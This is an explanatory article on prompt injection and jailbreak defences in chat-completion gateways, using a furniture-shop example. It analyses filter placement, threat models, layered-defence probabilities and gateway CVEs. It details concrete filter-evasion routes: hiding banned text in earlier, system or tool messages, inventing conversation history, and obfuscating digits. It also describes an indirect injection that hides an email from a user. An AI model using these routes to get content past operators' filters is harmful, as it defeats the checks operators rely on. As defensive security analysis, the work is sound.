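# Prompt injection and jailbreak attacks on chat-completion gateways

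## What does a chat-completion gateway do?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Many companies' applications send requests over the internet to a model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A chat-completion gateway is a server between the application and the provider. It receives each chat request, applies the company's rules to it and forwards the requests it accepts. The main model is the one that answers the request, as opposed to any smaller models inside the gateway. The filter is the part of the gateway that decides whether a request or an answer may pass, and vendors usually sell it as a "guardrail".

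Cloudflare, a network company, offers one such gateway. One reason to use it, according to Liao in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, is that providers build different safety features into their models, and a company that uses several models wants the same rules for all of them. Gateways also handle routine tasks, such as counting usage or switching to a backup model when the first one is down.

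A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce material that the rules forbid. A prompt injection is input that a model follows as an instruction, against the intent of the application's developer. Companies use filters to defend against both and to keep private data from leaking.

### One request, from application to answer

For example, a furniture shop might have a support assistant on its website. The shop has given its gateway two rules: customers' phone numbers must not reach the model provider, and the assistant must not discuss a lawsuit the shop is fighting. A customer has been asking about an oak table and now wants a phone call when it ships. The application sends the gateway a message list, which here contains six messages in order. Each message has content and a role, which shows whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool.

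| Message | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | system | The shop's standing instructions: help with orders, stay off the lawsuit |
| m₂ | user | A question about whether the oak table comes in a dark finish |
| m₃ | assistant | The model's request to look up the table in the stock database |
| m₄ | tool | The database's result: dark finish, two weeks' wait |
| m₅ | assistant | The model's answer to the customer, with the waiting time |
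| m₆ | user | An order for the table, with a phone number for the delivery call |

Only m₆ is new. The client (the program that makes the call, here the shop's application) has to resend the other five because the usual chat-completion call is stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. When the customer writes again, the application will send eight messages: these six, the answer to m₆ and the new question. Clients resend system prompts too. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a widely available gateway, Anthropic's Claude Desktop application sends a long system prompt with every request.

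The client therefore writes the whole list, including the roles. Nothing in the format proves that the main model wrote the messages labelled "assistant", or that the developer wrote the ones labelled "system". On LiteLLM's route for Anthropic's message format, an operator can tell the filter to skip the main system prompt, but the filter still scans any system messages inside the list because LiteLLM treats them as client input.

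The shop's gateway now selects the text its filter will read, called the inspected text. It replaces the phone number with a placeholder, checks for any mention of the lawsuit, and finds none. Then it forwards all six messages to the main model. The forwarded text is everything in the request that the main model receives, and it can be much longer than the inspected text. The model writes a confirmation, the gateway checks that too, and the application shows it to the customer. The application still holds the original m₆, so every later request includes the phone number and the gateway has to mask it again.

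Products differ in the details. The agentgateway document *About guardrails* describes a request passing through a quick pattern search, then an outside moderation service, and then the company's own checking program, if the operator has set up all three. A refusal at any stage blocks the request. If the request passes every stage, it goes to the model, and the answer passes through another set of filters on its way back.

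### When a filter can run, and what it can do

A filter that runs before the model call can stop a request from reaching the main model. According to Databricks' gateway documentation, *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, a request that fails the input check uses no tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers bill) on the main model. Filters also add delay. agentgateway puts a pattern search at under a millisecond and an outside moderation service at 50 to 200 milliseconds. Databricks allows a single filter call up to 30 seconds, in two attempts of 15 seconds each. Before the model call, a Databricks operator can run up to three blocking filters in parallel and then one masking filter, so the total delay is the time taken by the slowest blocking filter plus the masking filter.

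A gateway can hide that delay by running the filter in parallel with the model call and holding back the answer until the check ends. LiteLLM offers this as a setting. A parallel filter can accept or reject a request but cannot redact it, according to the documentation of Fiddler, a company whose filter plugs into LiteLLM. The model also keeps running after the filter rejects a request. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which covers the use of another company's filter, warns operators that they pay the full cost of an answer nobody will read. A parallel check on phone numbers would not help the furniture shop, because the provider would already have the number by the time the filter found it.

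The last opportunity to filter comes after the main model has answered. A filter here can catch a forbidden answer to an innocent-looking request, though the company has already paid for the answer. Products differ in how much of the conversation they give this filter. Databricks gives it only the text of the answer. LiteLLM sends Gray Swan's filter both the request conversation and the answer. Traefik's *LLM Guard* documentation describes a filter that works with many outside models and leaves out earlier messages unless the operator switches them on. This matters for short answers, because a filter can't tell whether "Yes, that is correct" is harmless or confirms something about the lawsuit without seeing the question.

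After a filter checks a message, the gateway can block, mask or log it. Blocking returns an error to the client. Databricks sends an HTTP 400 response with the name of the filter that flagged the request, and agentgateway sends a 403 unless the operator picks another code. Masking rewrites the text and passes it on. In Databricks' example, the gateway replaces an email address in a user's message with a placeholder before sending the message to the main model.

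When a filter is set only to log, the gateway records the filter's verdict but passes the text through unchanged. agentgateway recommends starting every new filter this way, because the log shows what the filter would have stopped in real traffic. Some of that will be false blocks, harmless requests that the filter would have refused, and the operator can adjust the filter before any customer is affected. agentgateway warns that a filter that calls an outside service adds the same delay and expense when logging as when enforcing its verdicts. LiteLLM has a variant that avoids the delay by scanning the logged request and answer in the background after the call has finished. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* offers a similar choice between flagging content, which the gateway logs for review, and blocking it.

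### Pattern lists, trained classifiers and language models as judges

The oldest kind of filter, and the least expensive to run, is a pattern list. It searches the text for fixed strings or for formats, such as sixteen digits in the layout of a card number. agentgateway includes patterns for card numbers, email addresses and US social security numbers, and operators can add their own. A pattern list is quick and gives the same result every time, and it is probably the right tool for the furniture shop's phone numbers. But it can't take meaning into account. A pattern for the word "lawsuit" will miss a customer who asks about "that business with the court", and it will stop one who mentions a lawsuit against his landlord. Patterns don't suit all private data either, and agentgateway directs operators who need to find the names of people or places to a custom program with a trained model. It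 still suggests patterns against known jailbreak phrases, though these can catch only phrases somebody has already written down.

A trained classifier instead learns from labeled examples to score how likely a new text is to belong to a given class. In an example from Traefik, a gateway uses Llama Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that classifies text but does not generate it. The gateway logs texts that score above 0.5 for later review and blocks those that score above 0.7.

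The third kind of filter is a general language model used as a judge. The policy is in plain language, and the model judges whether the text breaks it. Databricks had this in beta as of May 2026. The operator can use any model that the gateway serves over a chat interface, with either a ready-made policy (for private data, unsafe content, jailbreaks or invented facts) or a custom one of up to 5,000 characters. One of the company's sample policies keeps a support assistant on topic by allowing, for example, a question about how to get started with the product but not a request for a lasagne recipe. The judge must return a yes-or-no flag and may add a confidence between 0 and 1, but the gateway blocks on any yes regardless of the confidence.

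Databricks says that a judge can tell a real violation from a news report or a piece of fiction on the same subject, but it gives no figures on how often the judge gets this right. This ability is the main argument for the method, since a pattern list lacks it. Every check requires a second model call, which Databricks bills like any other. Results can also be inconsistent because language models pick their words partly at random. Traefik advises operators to set this randomness to zero for certain guard models, since the same text may otherwise pass one time and fail the next.

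A guard model is a filter that is itself a trained classifier or a language model, and the two categories overlap. Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model trained only to classify text. It replies with "safe" or "unsafe" and the codes of any categories the text violates. Traefik notes that the standard version ignores requests to reply in another format. According to Liao, Cloudflare built the first version of its filters on the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and used it on both prompts and answers.

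### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The term "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the maker's restrictions on what a device may run. "Prompt injection" is a newer term. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". That same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's model, were vulnerable to something like SQL injection, and called it a prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison independently coined the same term that September and popularized it.

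Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. A translation application, for example, gives a model an instruction to translate, followed by the text to translate. If that text contains an instruction of its own, the model may follow it, because it receives both as one stretch of text. Programmers can protect a database by sending the command and the data separately. Roles in chat requests are meant to provide a similar separation, but they are labels on text that the model reads all together, and a model can fail to treat text according to its label.

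A prompt injection is direct when the instruction comes from the user and indirect when it comes from material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect attacks in 2023. The user is often the victim of these attacks. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in an earlier edition of its list of security risks, describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page whose hidden instructions cause the model to leak the private conversation. It also describes a case with no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using a language model.

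A direct injection normally arrives in a user message, but an indirect one can arrive in a tool message. For example, m₄ would have carried an indirect injection if someone had tampered with the shop's stock database. A gateway filter that skips tool messages will miss such an injection.

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques, as Willison had earlier. An attack is a jailbreak if it gets the model to produce material its rules forbid, and a prompt injection if it gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions in place of those it was given, though the result may be something no general rule forbids, such as a wrong translation. One message can do both, as when a customer gets the shop's assistant to discuss the lawsuit, a forbidden topic, by persuading it to ignore its system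 prompt. Products also mix the two. For example, Databricks' ready-made jailbreak policy also covers attempts to override instructions or extract the system prompt, which many people would call injection.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its current list for applications built on large language models is the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (a model that can do too much on its own). None of the ten entries is called "jailbreak".

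Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners have ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although fairly few incidents have been recorded. Its rank therefore rests more on expert judgement than on recorded damage. The experts may still be right, since a victim may never learn that a hidden instruction was the cause. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names excessive agency as the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises in the same announcement that we should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and put firm limits on what it can reach and do. His advice also applies to gateways.

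### A notation for what a filter reads

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly what a filter has and has not judged. Let M = (m₁, ..., mₙ) be the message list that the gateway forwards to the main model. Let V(M) be the inspected text, the part of M that the filter reads (V for "view"). The filter gives this text a score s(V(M)), higher for text that looks worse, and the request passes if the score is below a threshold t:

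s(V(M)) < t

All three kinds of filter fit this form. A pattern list gives a score of 1 if a pattern matches and 0 if none does, so a threshold of 1 works. The judge at Databricks works the same way, since the gateway doesn't use its confidence. A classifier gives a range of scores, so the operator has to choose t. A lower t stops more attacks but also produces more false blocks. If a gateway runs several filters, each has its own V, s and t, and a request must pass them all. For a filter on answers, the inspected text is the answer, with or without the messages before it.

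The products above differ in V at least as much as they do in s.

| Filter | V(M) | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway, pattern list with default settings | System prompt, user and assistant messages, tool results | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Traefik, sample setup for a chat classifier | The first message only | The classifier's score for "unsafe" | 0.8 |
| Databricks, language model as judge | The last user message only | 1 for a flag, otherwise 0 | 1 |

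The furniture shop's request has six messages, so n is 6. The agentgateway filter would read text from all six, except the details of the model's database query in m₃, because by default it does not scan what a model sends to a tool. Traefik's sample setup would read m₁, the shop's own system prompt, which is about the least likely place for a customer's attack. An operator who copied that setup would have to change it for this application. The Databricks filter would read m₆.

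The main model receives all of M in each case, but the score depends only on V(M). Two requests with the same inspected text therefore get the same verdict from the same classifier or pattern list, even if the rest of their messages differ.

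## Who tries to get past the screening, and what counts as success?

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. At a gateway, attackers differ most in how much of the message list they can write. In the furniture shop's request, a customer typing on the website wrote m₂ and m₆. A program calling the gateway directly could have written all six messages, and an outsider who tampered with the stock database could have written part of m₄.

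### A person typing into an application

The shop's server keeps the conversation and builds the message list, so customers directly control only the text of the user messages. They can't edit the system prompt or write assistant messages, but they can influence the assistant's answers by what they ask for, and the server resends those answers with later requests.

They also start out knowing very little. *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting system prompts, assumes an attacker who knows only that a language model sits behind a chat interface, sees only its text replies, and can query it repeatedly within limits on rate and cost. Such an attacker does not know whether there is a filter or which messages it checks.

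How much a refusal reveals to an attacker depends on the application. Databricks sends an error message naming the filter to the shop's application, and the shop decides what the customer sees. If the application shows the same apology for every failure, the customer can't easily tell whether the filter stopped the message or the main model declined to answer. If the filter's apology is always worded the same way and the model's refusals vary, a few tries will probably reveal the difference. That helps an adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on earlier results. The number of tries depends on the shop's rate limits and the attacker's patience, and an attacker who has to log in also risks losing the account.

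This attacker usually wants forbidden content or the application's instructions. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a security test of language models that act through tools, includes a mental health chatbot that the attacker tries to provoke into foul language by typing into the chat. One rude answer does little harm to the person who provoked it, though a screenshot may embarrass the company. A leaked system prompt can matter more. A stranger who read the furniture shop's prompt would learn that the shop is fighting a lawsuit and would rather not discuss it. If the assistant can also issue refunds, a customer may try to persuade it to give one that the shop doesn't owe.

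### A client that writes the whole message list

Some people reach the gateway without an application in between. An employee with a gateway key can call it from their own program, and so can a thief who has copied a key. This attacker chooses the text and role of every message. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), OpenAI's Chat Completions format offers five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic's format has only user and assistant, with separate fields for system text and tool output. Google's has user and model, with a separate field for system instructions. Separate fields don't restrict this attacker, because the attacker's own program fills them in too.

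The client can therefore submit a conversation that never took place. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) accordingly treats the provider's own instructions and safeguards as trusted and all client-supplied history and tool feedback as untrusted. Anyone who holds the API key can label a message "assistant", so an operator who treats that label as a sign of safety is trusting the key holder.

Refusals are more informative here than on the shop's website. The attacker receives the gateway's error directly, and if the error names the filter, the attacker knows the main model did not refuse the request. If the gateway is open source, as LiteLLM is, the attacker can also study the code and run a private copy, although the operator's settings may differ from the defaults. A program can send attempts much faster than a person can type them, until it hits a rate limit or a spending cap. Failed attempts also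 cost little money when the filter blocks them before the model call.

This attacker mainly wants forbidden content, which they get under the company's name because the gateway forwards their request with the company's provider key. They wrote the system prompt, so extracting it is pointless unless the gateway adds its own instructions. Tool actions are less of a worry when the tools run on the attacker's own machine than when the company's servers carry out whatever call the model produces.

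### A third party whose text the model reads

The attacker behind an indirect prompt injection may never contact the gateway. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of the software that connects models to tools, describes an adversary who "controls content, not code". The content might be a web page, an email, a support ticket or a product description. The attacker wants the model to call a tool with arguments the attacker has chosen, for example to change the account that receives a payout, send a refund to the wrong person or pass on a secret. In one case in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, the attacker tries to collect the victim's entire chat history through an injection in the description of a weather tool that the victim has installed.

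The attacker normally doesn't see the conversation or any refusal. If the attack works, a refund arrives or stolen data turns up on the attacker's server. If it fails, the attacker sees no result and can't tell whether the filter caught the text, the model didn't act on it or nobody opened the email. Attempts still take little effort, since the attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies.

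Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition that gave attackers much better information than that. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions in emails, web pages, code files and other material across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and text hidden in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They also saw how the model responded and could try again.

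The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers see less than the participants did. That bound is reasonable for ordinary attackers but not guaranteed, since a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and more people like them might have done better. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns.

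In most scenarios, it counted an attack as successful only if the model called the tool and also kept the attack out of its final answer, so that the user would not notice. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of about 3% per attempt or 13% per submission. The published rates use attempts, which are better for estimating the chance that one more try will succeed, because participants saw the model's response before deciding what to submit.

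### Why an attack has to succeed twice

With a gateway in front of the model, an attack succeeds only if two things happen. The filter must pass the request, and the main model must then comply, which means that it writes the forbidden text, reveals the instructions or produces the unwanted tool call. The probability of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(pass) × P(comply given pass)

Suppose an attacker sends the furniture shop's gateway 1,000 different requests designed to make the assistant discuss the lawsuit. The filter passes 100 of them, so P(pass) is 10%. The main model discusses the lawsuit in 5 of those 100 cases, so P(comply given pass) is 5%. The chance that a single request succeeds is the product of these two probabilities, 0.5%, which matches the 5 successes in 1,000 requests. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. If the gateway also checks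 answers, the formula needs a third factor for the chance that the forbidden answer passes that check.

A filter's block rate shows how many attacks reach the main model, but not how many of those succeed. If a filter blocks 90% of attacks, at most 10% can succeed. Research on filters often measures only whether attacks get past the filter. When the target is a guard model, *DARWIN* (2026) gives an automated attacker up to 60 queries and counts a success if the guard model passes a text that still carries the harmful intent, whether or not any main model would have complied.

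Testing the main model alone, with no gateway in front of it, is not a reliable way to get the second factor. Suppose the shop sends the model the same 1,000 requests and the model complies with 50. That is also 5%, and multiplying again gives 0.5%, but this answer may be badly wrong because neither test measures how many of those 50 requests are among the 100 that the filter passes. All the rows below fit the same two measurements, 10% past the filter and 5% compliance from the model alone.

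| Requests that pass the filter and get compliance | P(comply given pass) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% |

The true figure could lie at either end of the range. The overlap would be small if heavily disguised requests pass because the filter can't interpret them, since the main model may not be able to either. It would be large if the requests that pass look like ordinary customer business, which may seem harmless to both the filter and the model.

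Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers of defence that receive the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which an attack gets past each layer on its own, the rate at which it gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. Multiplying the two rates is correct only when ρ is zero. The formula holds for any two yes-or-no outcomes, so it also covers a filter and a main model. With p₁ at 10% and p₂ at 5%, a correlation of about 0.3 gives the row with 25 successes, five times the product of the rates. The last row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, the highest possible with these two rates.

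Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested this on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model. They measured each safeguard separately, combined the results into an estimate for the whole stack, and compared that estimate with the results of attacking the stack itself. In every comparison precise enough to be conclusive, more attacks got through than the estimate predicted. The rate of false blocks was also higher than predicted, at 83% rather than 60%. The size of the error may not carry over to a current gateway, because Vicuna is an old model and most of the layers were separate safeguards rather than a filter and a main model, but there is no good reason to assume that the error would disappear.

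Their paper describes another way that tests can mislead. Researchers often let the attacker tailor a different prompt to each defence, so both defences may fail on the same forbidden topic even though no single prompt gets past both. A tester therefore has to follow the same request through the filter and into the model. When a gateway masks text, the main model receives a different request from the one the client sent, so the tester has to measure whether the model complies with the forwarded version.

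A filter's pass rate also varies by attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model held attack success to 3% against one automated attack, but a different attack reached 19% with a thirtieth of the search effort. Any value of P(pass) applies only to a particular set of requests, and the second factor has to come from the same set.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on summarising tasks that contained a planted, harmless tool call. The most effective kind of injection worked in half of 24 trials, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The paper also modelled defences that include a detector, but the detector's 60% catch rate was assumed rather than measured. Multiplying the assumed 40% miss rate by the measured 50% compliance rate would give a success rate of 20%, but that is only correct if the detector misses injections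 that work on the model as often as it misses those that fail.

The direct solution is to send attacks through the complete gateway and count how often the model complies with the requests that pass. This can take many requests, especially with a strict filter, because blocked requests don't count toward the rate. In the furniture shop's example, only 100 of the 1,000 requests reach the model, and 5 successes among those 100 are compatible with a true compliance rate of about 2% to 11%.

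### Breaking into the gateway itself

An attacker who takes over the gateway's server doesn't need to fool the filter or the main model. These break-ins exploit ordinary programming errors and need different defences from jailbreaks and prompt injections.

On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two such errors in LiteLLM. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Mateo Rojas-Carulla, who leads the company's research on AI agent security, as saying that anyone with an account on a vulnerable installation could take over the gateway. In the first flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-35029, LiteLLM failed to check whether a user who changed the gateway's configuration was an administrator. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that even a user with read-only access could exploit this to read files on the server, replace the administrator's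 login details and run outside code.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, allowed any gateway user to redirect LiteLLM's outgoing requests to their own server. Those requests carry the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so the attacker could collect the keys and run up charges on the company's accounts. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the first flaw and 5.3 for the second.

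LiteLLM had fixed both flaws six months before Check Point's article. *Security Update*, a notice from the company's two leading executives (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), lists the first as fixed in version 1.83.0. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that the second was fixed in version 1.83.9, released on 17 April. Version 1.83.9 therefore closes both, but operators should install a later release because it leaves other flaws open. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a separate chain of three flaws, which also led from a low-privilege account to full control, required version 1.83.14-stable. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a later flaw that let account holders redirect requests and capture provider keys, which LiteLLM fixed in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

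Attackers look for these openings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, dates the first flaw's publication to 6 April. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that decoy servers received the first requests to the affected function the next day. Between February and June, the decoys recorded about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions from 73 addresses. Most came with no key or a default one, and Zenity saw none that used a low-privilege account. This looks like strangers searching for badly configured gateways, and it doesn't show that account holders exploited the flaw. The evidence of exploitation is firmer for a different LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which let any key holder run commands on the server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*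 (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has confirmed that attackers are using it.

A customer on the furniture shop's website has no gateway account, so they could not have used the two flaws Check Point described through the chat window, but an employee with a key could have. Check Point advises operators to update, remove unneeded accounts, replace provider keys if an outsider may have had access, and test whether the limits on restricted users work.

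## What happens when the filter reads only the last user message?

Some gateways screen only the newest message in a request but forward the whole conversation to the main model. An attacker who knows this may not need to disguise forbidden text placed in an earlier message, because the filter never reads it. Ordinary customers can also get forbidden text past the filter by accident.

### A banned phone number in Apache APISIX

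Apache APISIX is an open-source gateway with a pattern-list filter for chat requests. The filter's documentation, *ai-prompt-guard*, gives an example in which an application asks a model whether somebody paid a fair price. The operator sets an allow pattern for dollar amounts, which the inspected text must match, and a deny pattern for US-format phone numbers, which it must not match.

In the first request, a system message asks for the rating and a user message says that John paid $12.5 for a coffee in El Paso. The gateway forwards the request and returns HTTP 200 with the model's answer that the coffee was expensive. If the user writes that John paid "a bit", the gateway returns HTTP 400 because the text doesn't match the allow pattern. If the user gives both the price and John's phone number, the gateway returns HTTP 400 with an error about prohibited content.

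The next two requests put the phone number outside the last user message. In the first, the number is in the system message, and the user message is the harmless one about the coffee. In the second, the number is in its own user message, followed by the one about the coffee. The gateway returns HTTP 200 both times, so OpenAI, the provider in the example, has received a number that the operator banned.

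Two settings produce this result, and both are off by default. The filter reads only user messages when `match_all_roles` is off, and only the last message when `match_all_conversation_history` is off. With both on, the gateway returns a 400 for each of the same two requests, but it still accepts a conversation in which the letter x replaces every digit of the phone number.

| Where the phone number is | Both settings off (default) | Only the role setting on | Only the history setting on | Both on |
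|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last message, from the user | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Second-last message, also from the user | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| System message at the start | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The documentation shows every result in the default column and the bottom two in the last column. Apache APISIX's test suite has a similar case for the role setting alone, which sends three system messages with a banned word in the middle one and passes if the gateway allows the request. The other results follow from the descriptions of the settings, and neither the documentation nor the test suite covers the history setting alone. Turning on only one of the two settings still leaves some messages unchecked.

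Turning on the history setting makes the deny rule stricter but the allow rule looser. According to *AI Prompt Guard Configuration*, documentation from API7, which sells a commercial version of APISIX, the filter joins the selected messages and the combined text has to match at least one allow pattern. A single match anywhere in the conversation is therefore enough. By default, the message about paying "a bit" gets a 400, but with the history setting on it would pass if the user had mentioned a price earlier.

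The allow pattern in the example is loose in any case. The dollar sign is optional and one digit is enough, so the pattern matches any text that contains a digit, including a phone number.

### When the last message is not from the user

By default, according to API7, the APISIX filter checks the final message in the list and reads it only if its role is "user". Otherwise, the filter reads nothing, even if there is an earlier user message. The Databricks judge, by contrast, reads the last user message even if other messages follow it.

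The furniture shop's six-message conversation, for example, took three requests because the model had to check the stock database for the table before it could answer the customer's first question.

| Request | Messages sent | APISIX reads, by default | APISIX reads, with only the role setting on | Databricks reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | m₁ and m₂ | m₂ | m₂ | m₂ |
| Second | m₁ to m₄ | Nothing | m₄ | m₂ |
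| Third | m₁ to m₆ | m₆ | m₆ | m₆ |

The second request ends with the database's result, which has the role "tool". APISIX reads none of this request by default, and the Databricks judge reads the customer's first question again. Neither reads m₄, so both would miss an indirect injection there.

The APISIX filter passes a request when it has nothing to read, even if the operator has set an allow pattern. One of the gateway's tests sets an allow pattern, leaves the role setting off, and sends a single system message that doesn't match. The expected result is that the request passes. This could easily surprise operators, since an allow list is meant to block anything that doesn't match.

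A harmless change to an application can disable the filter in this way. Suppose the shop's developers add a system message after each customer message to remind the model of its instructions. Requests with a new customer message now end with a system message, so the APISIX filter, on its default settings, no longer reads anything customers type. It returns no error to alert the shop. A client that writes its own message list can do the same on purpose.

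Kong, another gateway company, had a different fault in its prompt filter. When an operator configured the filter not to read the whole history, it read the first user message instead of the last. In the furniture shop's conversation, it would have read m₂ in all three requests and never m₆. Kong fixed this in version 3.8.0.0. An operator could easily have missed the fault, because a test with a single user message gives the same result whether a filter reads the first message, the last or all of them.

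### Why a better classifier doesn't help

Suppose that the inspected text V(M) is always the last message, whatever its role. Take two message lists that differ in everything except their last message, x:

M = (m₁, ..., mₙ₋₁, x)

M′ = (m′₁, ..., m′ₖ, x)

The filter reads x in both cases, so both requests get the same score:

s(V(M)) = s(V(M′)) = s(x)

If two conversations end with the same user message, a filter that reads only that message must pass both or block both. If only one of them breaks the rules, the filter will be wrong about one of them.

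The APISIX documentation shows two requests that end with the same sentence about a $12.5 coffee. The first is harmless, but the second has John's phone number in its second-last message. The gateway passed both. If it had read only the last sentence, it could not have blocked the second request without also blocking the first.

This result doesn't depend on how good the filter is. Suppose the furniture shop receives 1,000 requests that end with "Yes, please go ahead". In 990 of them the customer is confirming an order, and in the other 10 the customer is accepting an offer to explain the lawsuit. A filter that reads only the last message can pass all 1,000 and miss 10 violations, or block all 1,000 and produce 990 false blocks. A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so let q be the probability that it passes this one. On average, the results are:

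missed violations = 10q

false blocks = 990(1 − q)

With q at one half, the judge misses 5 violations and wrongly blocks 495 customers. A larger guard model, more training examples or a different threshold can only change q, and no value of q brings both numbers to zero.

Most operators would rightly let "Yes, please go ahead" through, because many customers write it. An attacker whose last message is an ordinary one will therefore get past the filter about as often as an ordinary customer does. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks on the shop, 0.5% succeeded, partly because the filter passed only 10%. If it passed 99% and the model's compliance rate stayed the same, about 5% would succeed, ten times as many. The compliance rate might well change, though, since a model may respond differently to a forbidden request that comes earlier in the conversation.

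The result holds for a filter that checks only the last message of each request. A gateway that stores a customer's earlier requests has more information. A separate filter on the model's answers may also catch a forbidden answer after the request has passed.

### Was every earlier message screened when it was new?

A reasonable argument for reading only the last message is that the filter read each earlier message when it was new and would have blocked it if it broke the rules. This holds if each request adds one user message to a history that has already passed the filter. Reading the earlier messages again takes time and, with a guard model, costs money.

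This argument depends on who keeps the conversation history. *Beyond Simple Forwarding*, a post by the engineer spacewander about content filtering in AI gateways, separates trusted clients from untrusted ones. A trusted client might be a company's own server that always appends the user's new message to the stored conversation. An untrusted client might be a program on the user's computer, where the user can change or invent earlier messages.

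A twenty-message conversation looks the same to the gateway whether it is real or invented. If an employee with a gateway key sends an invented conversation as a first request, the filter reads at most one message. It has never checked the rest, because none of them was the last message in an earlier request.

The argument also assumes that each request adds only one new message. In the APISIX example, John's phone number and the sentence about the coffee arrive in the same request as two separate user messages, so the number is never the last message. This can happen without bad intent. A customer of the furniture shop might send a phone number and then ask about delivery in a second message before the assistant replies. If the shop's application puts both messages in the same request, the filter reads only the question.

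A blocked message can also reach the provider in a later request, even when a trusted server keeps the history. Suppose the shop's gateway refuses messages with phone numbers instead of masking them. A customer sends an order with a phone number, the gateway returns a 400, and the application asks the customer to leave the number out. The customer writes, "Never mind the call, just send the table." If the application has kept the blocked message in its stored conversation, it sends that message again along with the new one. The filter reads only the new message and finds no number, so the gateway forwards both to the provider.

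As spacewander points out, developers can remove blocked content from the history. But the application has to do this, because the gateway doesn't hold the conversation, so the filter depends on code that its operator may not control. An employee who runs the gateway may not know how each of the company's applications handles a 400 error.

Masking has the same problem, because the shop's application still holds the unmasked m₆. When the customer writes again, m₆ is no longer last, so a filter that reads only the last message would forward it with the phone number intact. The provider would receive the number one message later than with no filter. To prevent this, the application has to store the masked version, or the gateway has to mask the earlier messages again on every request.

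Earlier messages also aren't rechecked when the filter's rules change. If a customer asks about the lawsuit on Monday and the shop bans the topic on Tuesday, the customer can continue the same conversation, and the gateway will send Monday's messages to the model without checking them against the new rule. Messages that passed while the filter was down also remain unchecked, if the operator had set the gateway to let requests through during an outage.

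The argument holds up best for an application whose server keeps the history, adds one user message at a time and deletes whatever the filter blocks. As long as the rules stay the same, the filter has then read every word the customer typed, but not the whole conversation. Of the furniture shop's six messages, APISIX reads only m₂ and m₆ by default over the three requests. The system prompt, m₁, is never last, and neither are m₃ and m₅, which the model wrote and which only a filter on answers could have checked. The database's result, m₄, is last in the second request but doesn't have the user role.

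The customer didn't write any of those four messages, so they are less of a worry when customers are the only attackers. However, a customer can still influence m₅, and an outsider can still tamper with m₄.

### A harmless message that refers to an earlier one

Even if the filter has read every message once, it has read each one separately, while the main model reads them together. People rarely repeat everything they have already said. They write "the second one" or "how long would that take?" and expect the model to work out what they mean from the earlier messages.

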